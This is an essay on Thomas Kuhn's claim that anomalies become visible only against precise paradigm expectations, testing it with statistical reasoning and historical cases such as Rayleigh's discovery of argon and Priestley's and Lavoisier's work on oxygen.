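# The claim that anomalies become visible only against firm shared expectations

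## What Kuhn claimed about anomalies and expectations

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that novelty ordinarily emerges only for the person who, "knowing with precision what he should expect", can recognise that something has gone wrong. He wrote at the end of the sixth chapter that "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm." He added that a more precise and far-reaching paradigm gives a more sensitive indicator of anomaly, and so more occasions for replacing the paradigm itself.

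Kuhn came to the history of science from physics. He graduated from Harvard in 1943 and did wartime research on countering radar, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*. He credited James Conant, then president of Harvard, with introducing him to the field. The cases in his book come mostly from physics, chemistry and astronomy, and his claim relies on those sciences' quantitative theories, special instruments and long common training.

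In Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, a paradigm starts from a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity, that is impressive enough to draw lasting followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. The community adopts the theory, the model solutions that students practise on, the instruments and the standards for a good answer. Normal science is the research that follows, which extends the paradigm to new cases, measures its constants more exactly and brings its predictions closer to observation. An anomaly is a result that violates what the investigators expected, and Kuhn chiefly meant expectations that come from a paradigm.

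In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn compared normal science to solving jigsaws and crosswords. The solver assumes that a solution exists and knows the rules it must obey, so only a lack of ingenuity can prevent success. Scientists can often anticipate most of the answer too, and the challenge is reaching it. They are prepared for only a small part of the range of results they could imagine, and when a project's result falls outside that part, colleagues usually attribute it to the researcher's failure rather than to a fact about nature.

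### Why research that avoids novelty keeps finding it

Kuhn opened the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* with a problem for that picture. Normal science does not aim at novelty "and, when successful, finds none". Yet scientists keep finding phenomena that nobody suspected, and history suggested to him that science has "a uniquely powerful technique for producing surprises". If both statements are true, research under a paradigm must be an effective way of changing paradigms.

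Kuhn's answer is that people who take the foundations of their field for granted can concentrate on a few esoteric problems and build elaborate apparatus for them, to obtain results they foresee. The same apparatus also produces effects that nobody could have met with cruder tools, and when theory and observation match closely, a small misfit stands out. The philosopher Samuel Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, resolves the apparent paradox in the same way, arguing that scientists can discover anomalies only with a very strong sense of what is normal, which normal science supplies.

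Kuhn found further support for his view in the fact that significant novelties often emerge from several laboratories at once. He took this as a sign of how traditional normal science is and how completely it prepares the way for its own upheavals. But laboratories that have the same equipment and work on the same problems may well produce the same strange effects at about the same time, so simultaneity alone does not show that exact expectations made anyone notice them.

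Kuhn had already made the argument in his 1959 lecture "The Essential Tension", at a University of Utah conference on how to identify creative scientific talent. He argued that nearly all research, even by the greatest scientists, is convergent, in that it rests on a settled consensus that scientists absorb in training. He was responding to the usual view of scientific creativity at the time, which prized divergent thinking, the readiness to drop accepted opinion and go off in new directions. Kuhn held that work inside a deep-rooted tradition does more to break traditions than work without common standards, because nothing else keeps attention fixed for so long on the exact spots where the tradition gives trouble. The tension is that a scientist has to be a traditionalist and an iconoclast at once. In *The Response to Crisis*, a later chapter of the book, he applied the phrase "essential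 tension" to the need for creative scientists to live at times in a world out of joint.

The lecture's argument may not apply to every kind of science. Andersen (2024) points out in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* that the argument assumes individuals working within isolated disciplines, as scientists did in the past. When a team draws on several disciplines, it is less clear which discipline's tradition should supply the expectations.

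Kuhn also largely conceded that a strong tradition can blind people. He wrote that normal science tends "at first to suppress" novelties, and that phenomena that do not fit the paradigm's box "are often not seen at all". In his introduction, he explained that fundamental novelties are suppressed because they are "necessarily subversive" of the commitments on which the research rests. He thought the suppression could not last, because those commitments always contain something arbitrary. Sooner or later, the ablest people in the field fail to solve a problem that known methods should solve, or a piece of routine equipment produces a result that they cannot reconcile with their expectations, however hard they try.

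This concession makes the claim harder to test, because Kuhn's account fits both scientists who ignore an anomaly, in the early phase, and scientists who seize on one, in the later phase. A fair test has to compare whether people with exact, shared expectations notice a given anomaly sooner or more often than people without them.

### Discovery in three stages

Kuhn held that discoveries of unforeseen phenomena follow a regular sequence. Scientists first become aware of an anomaly, meaning they recognize that nature has violated their expectations. They then explore it by varying the conditions and trying out ideas. The discovery is complete only when they have adjusted their theory so that they expect what was once anomalous. Until then, Kuhn wrote, the new fact is "not quite a scientific fact at all". He saw the same sequence in a psychological experiment with doctored playing cards.

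Because discovery takes time, Kuhn thought that there is often no answer to who discovered something and when. To discover a new sort of phenomenon is to recognise "both that something is and what it is", and the two recognitions can come years apart and from different people, as they did with oxygen. When scientists already have the right concepts, the two can happen at once. Schindler gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and recognised when they found it almost fifty years later. Kuhn counted such finds as ordinary successes of normal science. His claim about anomalies concerns discoveries for which a community is unprepared.

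Kuhn never said how much a discoverer has to get right about what the discovered thing is. The philosopher Robert Hudson proposed that any description good enough to pick out the object will do, provided the discoverer also demonstrates that the object is there. Schindler objects that on this view the first person to produce cathode rays, perhaps Julius Plücker in 1858, discovered the electron almost forty years before J. J. Thomson. But if the description must be wholly right, perhaps nobody has discovered the electron yet. Schindler proposes that discoverers must identify enough of the thing's essential properties to tell it apart from everything else known at the time.

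That dispute is about the end of the process, whereas Kuhn's remarks on precise expectations are about the beginning, when someone realises that a result is wrong and may not know why.

### Four claims in one

Kuhn's sentences about precision and the paradigm run together several ideas that could be true or false separately:

1. An anomaly exists only relative to some expectation.
2. More precise expectations reveal more anomalies.
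3. A community must share the expectations; it is not enough for one person to hold them.
4. One dominant framework reveals anomalies better than several competing ones.

An anomaly requires an expectation almost by definition. If the word means a result that violates what investigators expected, then investigators who expected nothing cannot find one, though they may still notice and record something odd. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn gives the example of eighteenth-century experimenters who measured electrical attraction with pan balances. Their results were neither consistent nor simple, and without the later theory of how charges act on one another, nobody could say what the numbers showed, so they remained "mere facts". No experiment could refute the claim insofar as it is a definition, but Kuhn's wording adds a stronger claim, that the expectations must come from the *paradigm*.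 Everyday experience or earlier readings on the same instrument can also create expectations, and a result that violates them is an anomaly in the same sense. How much investigators can notice with only these expectations is an empirical question.

The claim about precision can also be tested against evidence, and it seems plausible. Kuhn recalls in *The Response to Crisis* that for sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth, which slowly shifts) was only half the observed motion. Someone who expected only that the perigee would move would have had no reason to question either figure. But a result that falls outside a narrow expected range also gives colleagues grounds for blaming the researcher. Precise expectations could therefore increase the number of misfits that appear in the data much more than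 the number that scientists accept as real.

Kuhn wrote in *The Route to Normal Science* that before Newton, each writer on optics felt forced to rebuild the field from its foundations, chose his observations fairly freely, and often addressed his book to rival schools as much as to nature. With a common paradigm, a scientist can begin where the textbook stops and assume that colleagues know the background to a result. These are good reasons to think that a community with shared expectations works more efficiently, but they don't settle whether a lone investigator with exact private expectations would miss anything that a community would catch.

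Expectations can be shared without one school dominating a field, since the members of each rival school can share their own. Kuhn based his case for dominance on how competing schools treat awkward facts. Each emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best, and dealt with the others through makeshift additions or left them for later. He quoted Francis Bacon's maxim that truth "emerges more readily from error than from confusion". He also observed that as chemists multiplied versions of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, it became harder to know what the theory was. When a theory is that unclear, it rules out very little, so few results can count against it.

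Kuhn's own history of electricity fits the argument less well. He wrote that the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, came in the 1740s from one of several competing schools. Its members did share a theory, that electricity is a fluid, and Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have hit on the jar. So the case supports the role of shared expectations but counts against the need for a dominant framework. He also remarked that in the half-century after 1740, when Franklin's theory came to unite the field, electricians added few new sorts of phenomena to their lists. He thought their work gained depth instead, through better instruments, exact measurement and more esoteric problems. Critics dispute whether that kind of depth yields more anomalies in the long run than a contest between schools does. One of them, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, objected that some anomalies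 stay hidden until a rival theory exposes them.

### Precision, firmness and instruments

The phrase "firm expectations" can refer to precision, which is how narrow a range of results an expectation allows, or to firmness, which is how reluctant people are to give the expectation up when a result contradicts it. Either can occur without the other. A researcher can refuse to give up a vague doctrine, or predict a value to four decimal places from a hypothesis she would readily abandon.

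In Kuhn's account, precision makes a misfit visible, while firmness, which he called resistance, governs how scientists respond to it. Resistance keeps them from being "lightly distracted", and it means that the anomalies which do change a paradigm will first have penetrated existing knowledge "to the core". Patience was the right response to the problem of the moon's perigee. A few people proposed altering Newton's law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake lay in the mathematics of applying it. Astronomers were just as patient about a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, but in that case Newton's theory was at fault, and the discrepancy vanished only with Einstein's general theory of relativity. An astronomer could hardly have told the two cases apart from the discrepancy alone. Kuhn thought scientists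 had little choice but to be patient, since anyone who stops to examine every anomaly "will seldom get significant work done". That is an argument about how to use research time. Evidence that precise predictions expose anomalies doesn't support stubbornness, and Kuhn's own remarks on suppression suggest that stubbornness makes anomalies harder to notice.

Expectations also have different sources. A theoretical expectation is a prediction that follows from a theory. An instrumental expectation is an assumption, often unspoken, that comes with choosing and using an apparatus or a standard test. Kuhn argued in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* that whoever decides to use a device in a particular way assumes that "only certain sorts of circumstances will arise". No established theory ruled out X-rays, yet their discovery shocked physicists, who had long run similar equipment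 without allowing for such radiation.

This widens his claim considerably. If a breach of laboratory habit is enough to cause a shock, a field can have anomalies before it has much theory, provided its members share procedures. The same habits can also hide a novelty, because a standard test sorts results into the categories its users planned for. Kuhn asked whether scientists should therefore abandon standard tests and instruments, since these so often mislead them, and answered that research without them was inconceivable.

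## Why precise predictions should make deviations easier to detect

Kuhn's idea that precise expectations expose anomalies is easiest to examine when the prediction and the result are both numbers. Suppose an investigator expects the value m and measures the value x. The gap between them means little until she knows how far apart the two could easily lie when nothing is wrong, so she divides it by the combined uncertainty:

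z = |x − m| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here |x − m| is the size of the gap in either direction, s₁ is the uncertainty of the prediction and s₂ is the uncertainty of the measurement. Both uncertainties are standard deviations, which measure how widely values scatter around their average. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares is the usual way to combine independent errors. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, chance alone produces a z above 2 about once in 22 comparisons and a z above 3 about once in 370.

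When an expectation is vague, the prediction's uncertainty, s₁, is large, so z stays small however carefully the investigator measures, and almost any result counts as agreement. A sharper prediction reduces s₁, so the same gap between prediction and measurement gives a larger z. Once s₁ is far below the measurement uncertainty, s₂, only better instruments can raise z, so a precise theory is little help to someone with crude apparatus. Both uncertainties must also be realistic, since an investigator who underestimates either one will find anomalies where there are none.

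Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome as −log p, where p is the probability that the observer gave it beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 carries one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 carries three. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over 100 possible readings gives each a probability of 0.01, so every reading carries 6.6 bits. Someone who puts 0.99 on a single reading and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 gets about 0.01 bits if she is right and 13.3 bits if she is wrong, so she, unlike the first observer, has a reason to look more closely at some readings than at others.

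The two measures are closely related. If errors are normally distributed with combined uncertainty s, and p is now a probability density, the surprise in natural logarithms is z²/2 + ln(s√(2π)). The second term is the same for every result, so z alone determines which results are more surprising.

### Rayleigh's nitrogen

The English physicist Lord Rayleigh found a small gap of this kind while measuring the densities of gases. He first made nitrogen by bubbling air through liquid ammonia and passing it through a red-hot tube, where hydrogen from the ammonia burned up the oxygen. A few weighings agreed, and he thought the work was complete. He then decided he ought to try the usual method too, which removes the oxygen with red-hot copper. As he recalled in *Argon*, an 1895 lecture, he fully expected the same value. The gas from the copper method was heavier by one part in a thousand, and the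 difference became clearer when he repeated the work.

In 1892 Rayleigh published a letter in *Nature*, *Density of Nitrogen*, asking for explanations of a difference in his density measurements. He described the difference as small in itself but "entirely outside the errors of experiment". Chemists sent him useful suggestions, but none explained it. He then tried to enlarge the difference. In the ammonia method, only about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from the air. When he replaced the air with pure oxygen, all of the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the difference grew to about half a per cent.

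His paper of April 1894, which Rayleigh (1903) reprinted in *Scientific Papers*, lists the individual weighings of gas in the same glass globe. They give these averages and standard deviations:

| Source of the nitrogen | Weighings | Mean weight (g) | Standard deviation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, with oxygen removed by hot iron or ferrous hydrate | 7 | 2.31011 | 0.00014 |
| Nitric oxide, nitrous oxide or ammonium nitrite | 8 | 2.29947 | 0.00138 |

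The nitrogen from air and the chemical nitrogen differ in weight by 0.0106 g. If the nitrogen from air is the expectation and a chemist would have tolerated a difference of 1 per cent, s₁ is 0.0231 g and z for a typical weighing of the chemical nitrogen is 0.46, which nobody would notice. With Rayleigh's actual precision, s₁ is 0.00014 g and z is 7.7. The two calculations differ only in s₁, the width of the expectation.

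The original gap of one part in a thousand was harder to distinguish from measurement scatter. If the weighings of the ammonia gas scattered as little as those of nitrogen from air, z was about 11. If they scattered as much as the later weighings of chemical nitrogen, z was only 1.7. Rayleigh's remark that his first results were concordant suggests the higher figure.

Rayleigh took from chemistry the assumption that pure nitrogen has one density, whatever its source, but the precision of his expectation came from his own weighings. Chemists had no sufficiently exact figure for that density. The best available atomic weight for nitrogen, from the chemist Jean Stas, was 14.049 on a scale where oxygen is 16. Rayleigh's chemical nitrogen implied 14.003 and his nitrogen from air about 14.07, so Stas's figure lay between them and could not show which gas was abnormal.

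Rayleigh's precise expectation about the density of nitrogen was largely private. In 1893 he compared his density for nitrogen from air with three earlier determinations. After corrections for the shrinkage of the emptied globes, the four values differed by up to 0.14 per cent, more than the discrepancy that had first puzzled him. He observed that different experimenters usually agree with one another less well than each experimenter's own results would suggest. A chemist who relied on the published densities could easily have overlooked that first discrepancy. The episode is good evidence for Kuhn's claim about precision, but it doesn't show that a community has to share a precise expectation before anyone can detect a misfit.

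### Kuhn's own argument from numbers

Kuhn made his case for quantitative expectations in his 1961 paper "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science". *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* (Bokulich and Bocchi 2024) reconstructs its argument. The title refers to Kuhn's joking law that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Expected numbers can come from a theory or, as in Rayleigh's case, from earlier measurements. Either way, results always differ somewhat from expectations, because theories idealise and laboratories contain disturbances that nobody has allowed for. A real pendulum's string has weight, for example, and air slows the bob.

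If every experiment misses its prediction, a difference alone cannot count as an anomaly. Kuhn answered that each field has a standard of "reasonable agreement", which changes with time. In spectroscopy it meant agreement in the first six or eight digits of a wavelength. In the theory of stellar magnitudes, a prediction within a factor of ten was often good enough. Like the denominator in z, these standards set the scale for judging a discrepancy, so one that would alarm a spectroscopist would go unnoticed in the theory of stellar magnitudes.

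Kuhn thought that the great majority of discrepancies disappear when scientists look more closely. Some come from the instruments, some from approximations in the theory, and some do not recur. The anomalies that matter are the ones that persist after experimenters have stabilised their measurements and theorists have checked their approximations.

Bokulich and Bocchi illustrate the process with the speed of light, which the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge reviewed in 1929. Albert Michelson had measured 299,796 km per second, with an error of 4. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had reported 299,710, with an error of 30. If the stated errors are standard deviations, z for the two results is 2.8, large enough to cause concern. Birge corrected the Rosa and Dorsey value to 299,790, with an error of 10, which reduced z to 0.6. The corrected value is close to the modern one of 299,792, so in this case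 the discrepancy came from Rosa and Dorsey's original result rather than from the physics.

Corrections of this kind also reveal a weakness in the formal argument, because the formula for z treats the measurement as independent of the prediction. Kuhn held that scientists inevitably judge an instrument partly by whether its results agree with existing theory. He added, in a passage that Fisher quotes in *Kuhn and Measurement*, that they often cannot get numbers that compare well with theory until they know which numbers they should be getting. An experimenter who keeps adjusting her apparatus until x approaches m, and then stops, will report a small z whether or not the theory is right. A precise prediction gives her a more exact target, which can help her accidentally remove an anomaly that the prediction could have exposed.

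### Artefact or flaw

A large z makes chance an unlikely explanation for a discrepancy, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose investigators assign a prior probability of 0.001 to a flaw in the framework and 0.05 to an artefact they failed to notice. If either would certainly produce the discrepancy, observing it leaves the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged, so the artefact is still 50 times as likely. Raising z from 8 to 80 would not change that ratio. It is therefore sensible for investigators to check their seals and reagents before they question the theory.

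Now suppose that three laboratories do the experiment, each with a 0.05 risk of such an artefact, and all three find the discrepancy. If the risks are independent, the probability of three artefacts is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125. The probability of the flaw is still 0.001, so the flaw is now favoured by 8 to 1. With only two laboratories, artefacts would still be favoured by 2.5 to 1. The calculation overstates the probability of the artefact explanation, because it assumes that separate faults would all produce the same discrepancy, when in practice they would usually differ in size or direction.

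Shared expectations are useful because other laboratories can repeat a result only if they know the procedure, the number it should yield and how large a deviation is worth reporting. A community that shares this knowledge can turn one person's odd reading into evidence against its own theory, which a lone investigator cannot easily do by repeating the same procedure.

But independence is a strong assumption. Laboratories that buy a reagent from the same supplier, or learned the same faulty procedure, can all get the same wrong result. If the chance of a common fault is 0.01, the artefact remains at least 10 times as probable as the flaw, however many laboratories take part. Shared training and standard equipment therefore make it more likely that every laboratory makes the same mistake, even though they also make results easier for others to repeat.

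The prior probability that investigators give to a flaw in the framework is one way to represent how firm their expectations are. If they put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, an artefact is still 125 times as probable as a flaw after three laboratories agree, and it takes five to make the flaw more probable. Strong confidence in the framework therefore delays recognition of a flaw, but only a prior of zero, which amounts to dogma, prevents it regardless of how many laboratories replicate the result.

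### How Rayleigh ruled out the artefacts

Rayleigh had no group of laboratories repeating his comparison, so he varied the methods himself. He suspected impurities first. Leftover oxygen would have made the nitrogen from air too heavy, but it would have taken about 1 per cent oxygen to explain the original gap, and a chemical test detected none. Hydrogen would have made the chemical nitrogen too light. To test this, he added hydrogen to nitrogen from air, in one trial enough to lower the weight by about 4 per cent if it had remained. The weight stayed the same because the hot copper oxide in his apparatus burned the hydrogen away.

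Several correspondents had suggested that some of the chemical nitrogen had split into single atoms, and at first Rayleigh leaned towards this idea. Free atoms should soon recombine, so he stored a sample for eight months and weighed it again, but it was as light as before.

Rayleigh also looked for faults that his methods might share. Most of them passed the gas over red-hot metal. He and the chemist William Ramsay reported that nitrogen from ammonium nitrite weighed 2.2987 g whether they purified it at red heat or in the cold, so the hot metal was not what made chemical nitrogen light. But one sample of nitrogen from urea was about 36 mg heavier than other chemical nitrogen, more than three times the gap that led to the discovery of argon. Rayleigh and Ramsay concluded that nitrogen from urea still needed treatment with hot metals, and they did not announce a new gas. Samples treated this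 way averaged 2.2985 g, in line with other chemical nitrogen.

By this stage one of the two gases had to be a mixture. If it was the nitrogen from chemical compounds, there would have to be two kinds of nitric acid, which hardly fitted what chemists knew about the acid. If it was the nitrogen from air, the atmosphere contained an unknown gas. Rayleigh and Ramsay admitted it was improbable that a gas present all around us in enormous quantities had gone unsuspected for so long, but they accepted it because the alternatives fitted the evidence less well. They went on to isolate the gas, which they named argon and which makes up about 1 per cent of atmospheric nitrogen. As a further check, they extracted nitrogen from air with magnesium, converted it to ammonia and recovered the nitrogen from the ammonia. It weighed 2.2992 g, almost exactly the same as nitrogen from chemical compounds.

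### Mayo's version without the commitment

Rayleigh's procedure resembles normal science as the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) describes it in *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science*. Kuhn had contrasted his view with that of Karl Popper, for whom science consists in trying to refute theories, and had even written that a field becomes a science by abandoning critical discourse. Mayo replies that the puzzles of normal science test small, local hypotheses rather than the whole framework. These tests need to be severe, meaning that scientists should accept a hypothesis only if it has passed a test it would very probably have failed had it been wrong. Rayleigh's added hydrogen is a good example, because if his copper oxide had been letting hydrogen through, he would have detected it in the weight.

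Mayo develops the point through Kuhn's example of astrology. Astrologers had reasonable excuses for their failed predictions, since few people knew the exact moment of their birth and the astronomical tables were poor. Kuhn concluded that the failures gave astrologers no puzzles to work on. Mayo attributes this to noise. With so many uncontrolled sources of error, nobody could trace a failure to a particular cause, so it was neither a reason to revise a specific claim nor a fair reason to reject astrology as a whole. In the formula, the denominator was too large for any failure to be informative.

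Kuhn defended commitment to the paradigm as good research strategy. Mayo agrees that scientists should not blame a fundamental theory for a single failed prediction, but only because anyone who regularly did so would usually be wrong. The calculation with a 50 to 1 ratio supports the same policy, although her argument doesn't rely on prior probabilities. But by the same standards, scientists may not explain an anomaly away once repeated tests have shown that it is real and that local explanations fail.

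This leads Mayo to reject Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which each side defends its paradigm by that paradigm's own standards. She argues that the tools for detecting error come from statistics, mathematics and the theory of instruments, and that supporters of rival theories can share them. In her view, Kuhn gave no good reason to think experiments can never settle such disputes, though she does not claim they always do. Her version keeps the most convincing part of his argument, that exact work on narrow problems exposes errors, but drops the idea that scientists must also be committed to the framework. She acknowledges that nothing guarantees scientists follow these standards, but thinks most of the important episodes fit them.

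### From the formula to real scientists

A formal argument can establish how much a discrepancy should count, given certain uncertainties and priors, but not that scientists hold those priors or weigh evidence this way. They seldom write down the probability that their framework is flawed, and they can decide to tolerate larger discrepancies after seeing a result that doesn't fit. The formula also applies only after someone has noticed the reading, and laboratory experiments suggest that expectation can delay this.

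Even Rayleigh, who did almost everything right, nearly missed the discrepancy. He thought his work was complete after the ammonia method, and more weighings of the same kind would never have revealed it. He found it because he thought it good practice to use a second method. In his lecture he admitted that he had at first regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience", and he warned against the natural instinct to get rid of a discrepancy instead of magnifying it.

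About a century earlier, the chemist Henry Cavendish had asked whether the nitrogen in air was all of one kind. He mixed it with oxygen, passed electric sparks through the mixture, and absorbed the products. A small residue remained, about 1/120 of the original nitrogen. That is close to the proportion of argon, so he had probably collected the gas that Rayleigh and Ramsay later named. Cavendish concluded only that any second ingredient could make up no more than 1/120 of the whole. Unless he knew how much ordinary nitrogen his method would leave behind, he had no exact figure to compare with the residue and could not tell from its size that it was a new gas.

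## Oxygen, X-rays and nuclear fission in Kuhn's account

Chemists of the 1770s had a test that measured how fit a gas was to breathe, and it played a large part in the discovery of oxygen. Oxygen is the longest example in Kuhn's *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, which then discusses X-rays and the Leyden jar and briefly mentions uranium fission. Kuhn chose X-rays and the jar because they differed from oxygen and from each other, and he wanted to represent the main ways discoveries come about. His cases therefore illustrate his claim but do not test it. Readers can still check them against the original papers, and those on oxygen support some of his account and show that some of it needs correcting.

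### The test for good air

In June 1772 Joseph Priestley, an English minister and experimenter, dissolved brass in nitric acid and collected a gas that he called nitrous air, now known as nitric oxide. When he mixed it with common air over water, the mixture turned red and shrank. In the first volume of his *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air*, he reported that only breathable air shrinks this way, and nearly in proportion to its fitness for breathing. He had previously judged air by how long a mouse survived in it, but now he added one measure of nitrous air to two measures of the sample and read the volume that remained.

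Two volumes of nitric oxide combine with one volume of oxygen (2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂), and the product dissolves in water, so each volume of oxygen consumed removes three volumes of gas. With one measure of nitric oxide and two of common air, the 0.42 measures of oxygen in the air combine with 0.84 measures of nitric oxide. This removes 1.26 of the three measures and leaves 1.74, nearly all of it nitrogen. With two measures of pure oxygen instead of air, the nitric oxide runs out after combining with half a measure of oxygen. This removes 1.5 measures and leaves 1.5, all of it oxygen.

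If f is the fraction of oxygen in the sample, the residue is 3 − 6f measures until f reaches one quarter. Above that it is always 1.5:

| Oxygen in the sample | Residue with 1 measure of nitric oxide | Residue with 4 measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 2.40 | 5.40 |
| 21% (common air) | 1.74 | 4.74 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.00 |

The usual dose therefore worked well for comparing common air with air that candles or animals had spoiled, which was Priestley's main use for it. But the scale ended just above common air, so an experimenter who never changed the dose could not have distinguished air with a little extra oxygen from pure oxygen.

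Kuhn described the same proportions, two measures of gas to one of nitric oxide, but gave a different result. He wrote that common air was known to leave one measure, and that Priestley and the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier both found close to one measure with oxygen. Common air cannot leave so little, because its nitrogen doesn't react and alone fills 1.58 measures. Priestley's results agree with this calculation: he found about 1.78 measures after a few minutes and 1.6 after a day or two. Kuhn may have had in mind a different version of the test, in which the experimenter shakes equal measures of air and nitric oxide together at once. The oxygen can then take up almost four times its own volume of nitric oxide, and about one measure remains.

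The mistake does not undermine Kuhn's main point, that the standard procedure made oxygen look like ordinary air. He inferred that anyone committed to this procedure was also committed to the belief that no gas could behave as oxygen did. Nobody had to state that belief, because the choice of dose implied it.

In practice the readings were also erratic. According to *Air and Water* (Jungnickel and McCormmach, 2016), they varied with the order of mixing, the purity of the water and how briskly the experimenter shook the bottle, and nobody yet understood why. The physicist Marsilio Landriani toured Italy with such an instrument and found the air bad wherever people said it was bad. The writer Tiberius Cavallo concluded that Landriani was biased and his instrument inexact. Cavendish later refined the method, made about 500 trials over sixty days, and found no difference in the air from place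 to place or day to day. When a test is crude, its errors can allow experimenters to find what they expect.

### What Scheele expected

The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele may have been the first to make oxygen. According to the preface to *Discovery of Oxygen, Part 2*, an English edition of his 1777 treatise, his laboratory notes show that he had obtained it by more than one method at least as early as Priestley. Kuhn left Scheele out because his work was published too late to affect what happened.

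Scheele accepted the phlogiston theory and thought that air drew phlogiston out of other substances. In one experiment he sealed a sulphur solution in a bottle for two weeks and found that 6 of every 20 parts of the air had vanished. He reasoned that the remaining air must be heavier than ordinary air, since it had contracted and gained phlogiston. When he weighed it, he was perplexed to find it slightly lighter. After further trials, he concluded that air consists of two fluids and that only one of them attracts phlogiston. He estimated that this fluid made up between a quarter and a third of air, which is somewhat too high for oxygen.

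This episode supports Kuhn's claim better than some of his own examples. A definite prediction from an accepted theory failed, and the failure led Scheele towards the right answer about air without forcing him to give up the theory.

### Priestley's seven months

Priestley gave an unusually candid account of his work in the second volume of *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air*, published in 1775, dating his steps and admitting to a good deal of confusion. On 1 August 1774 he used a large lens to heat the red oxide of mercury and collected the gas that came off. A candle burned in it with a remarkably vigorous flame. The only gas he knew that behaved like this was nitrous oxide, which he had made by treating nitrous air with iron, but no nitric acid had gone into making his powder.

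Priestley suspected an artefact, just as Rayleigh did when his nitrogen weighed too much. The apothecary might have sold him a similar red powder that is made with nitric acid. A fellow chemist supplied a sample he could vouch for, and in October Priestley obtained another in Paris, where he mentioned his surprise to Lavoisier. Both samples gave the same gas. On 19 November he found that it still supported a flame after long shaking in water, whereas a few moments of shaking would have spoiled nitrous oxide. He was now sure that the two gases differed, but because he hardly suspected that the new one was breathable, he did not apply his own test for breathable air to it until March.

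On 1 March 1775 Priestley finally mixed one measure of nitrous air with two of the new gas. The mixture shrank about as much as it would have with common air, so he concluded that he had common air. He later wrote that the colour had in fact been deeper and the shrinkage somewhat greater, and that he would have noticed if he had not been possessed by "the notion of there being no air better than common air". By the calculation, the residue should have differed by up to a quarter of a measure. That was small, but he had earlier thought he could use this test to detect how a few visitors altered the air in his study. He had been paying attention to small differences only when they were in the direction he expected.

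The next day he put a candle into the mixture. If he had started with common air, the candle should have gone out, but it burned better than in ordinary air. He could not remember why he had tried this, and thought he never would have if he had not happened to have a lighted candle in front of him for another purpose. On 8 March a mouse lived for half an hour in a quantity of the gas, when a quarter of an hour was usual. Mice varied too much for him to be certain, so on 9 March he tested the air the mouse had been breathing.

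This time he strongly expected a quite different result, because common air that a mouse had breathed for so long would scarcely react. Nearly three measures should have remained, but only about 1.56 did. The next morning he added a second measure of nitrous air. Common air would have been saturated by then, so the mixture should have grown by a whole measure, to about 2.56. To his "utter astonishment", it shrank to about one.

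The reading of 1.56 was barely below the 1.6 that common air could leave, and Priestley might well have ignored it again if the sample had been fresh. He could not ignore it after a mouse had breathed the air, because long experience had taught him what breathing does to air. He recognised the anomaly because he had exact expectations, as Kuhn's claim requires, but they were expectations about test readings, and he had worked out most of them in his own experiments over the previous three years, though other chemists were taking up the test.

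Kuhn wrote that Priestley abandoned the standard proportions "only much later" and partly by accident. By Priestley's dates, he did so nine days after first testing the gas. Most of the seven months' delay came before that first test, which he hadn't thought worth making. Kuhn also wrote that Priestley found almost no residue when he used four times the usual nitric oxide. The table shows why pure oxygen would leave none, but the smallest residue Priestley gives in this account is a third of a measure, from one measure of gas obtained from red lead and two of nitric oxide. If his nitric oxide was pure, the gas from red lead was about 89 per cent oxygen.

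In his letter of 15 March in *An Account of Further Discoveries in Air*, Priestley told the Royal Society that the new gas was five or six times better than common air. He called his test "most accurate and infallible", though he had found out five days earlier how it had misled him. Pure oxygen contains 4.8 times as much oxygen as air, and Cavendish put it at nearly 5 on a scale where common air was 1. Priestley named the gas dephlogisticated air, believing it contained less phlogiston than common air, and never accepted that it was a separate substance.

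### Lavoisier's doubts

Lavoisier came to the gas through a different problem, the weight that metals gain when roasted. Chemists had found this gain in more and more metals, although the phlogiston theory held that roasting drives something out of them. Some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. In the autumn of 1772 Lavoisier burned phosphorus and sulphur, and turned lead calx, the powder formed by roasting lead, back into metal. Late that year he left a sealed note with the secretary of the French Academy. In Kuhn's summary, he wrote there that he was convinced that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere and that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory.

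The historian Henry Guerlac thought this was the decisive step in the chemical revolution. He stressed in *Lavoisier—The Crucial Year* (1961) that Lavoisier took it well before anyone had discovered oxygen, and before he even suspected that there were chemically different gases. Lavoisier later weighed everything that entered or left a reaction, including gases. Chemists had long assumed that matter neither appears nor disappears in a reaction, so any gain in weight had to have a source. That assumption was as exact as any expectation held by the chemists in this episode, and it was not part of the phlogiston theory.

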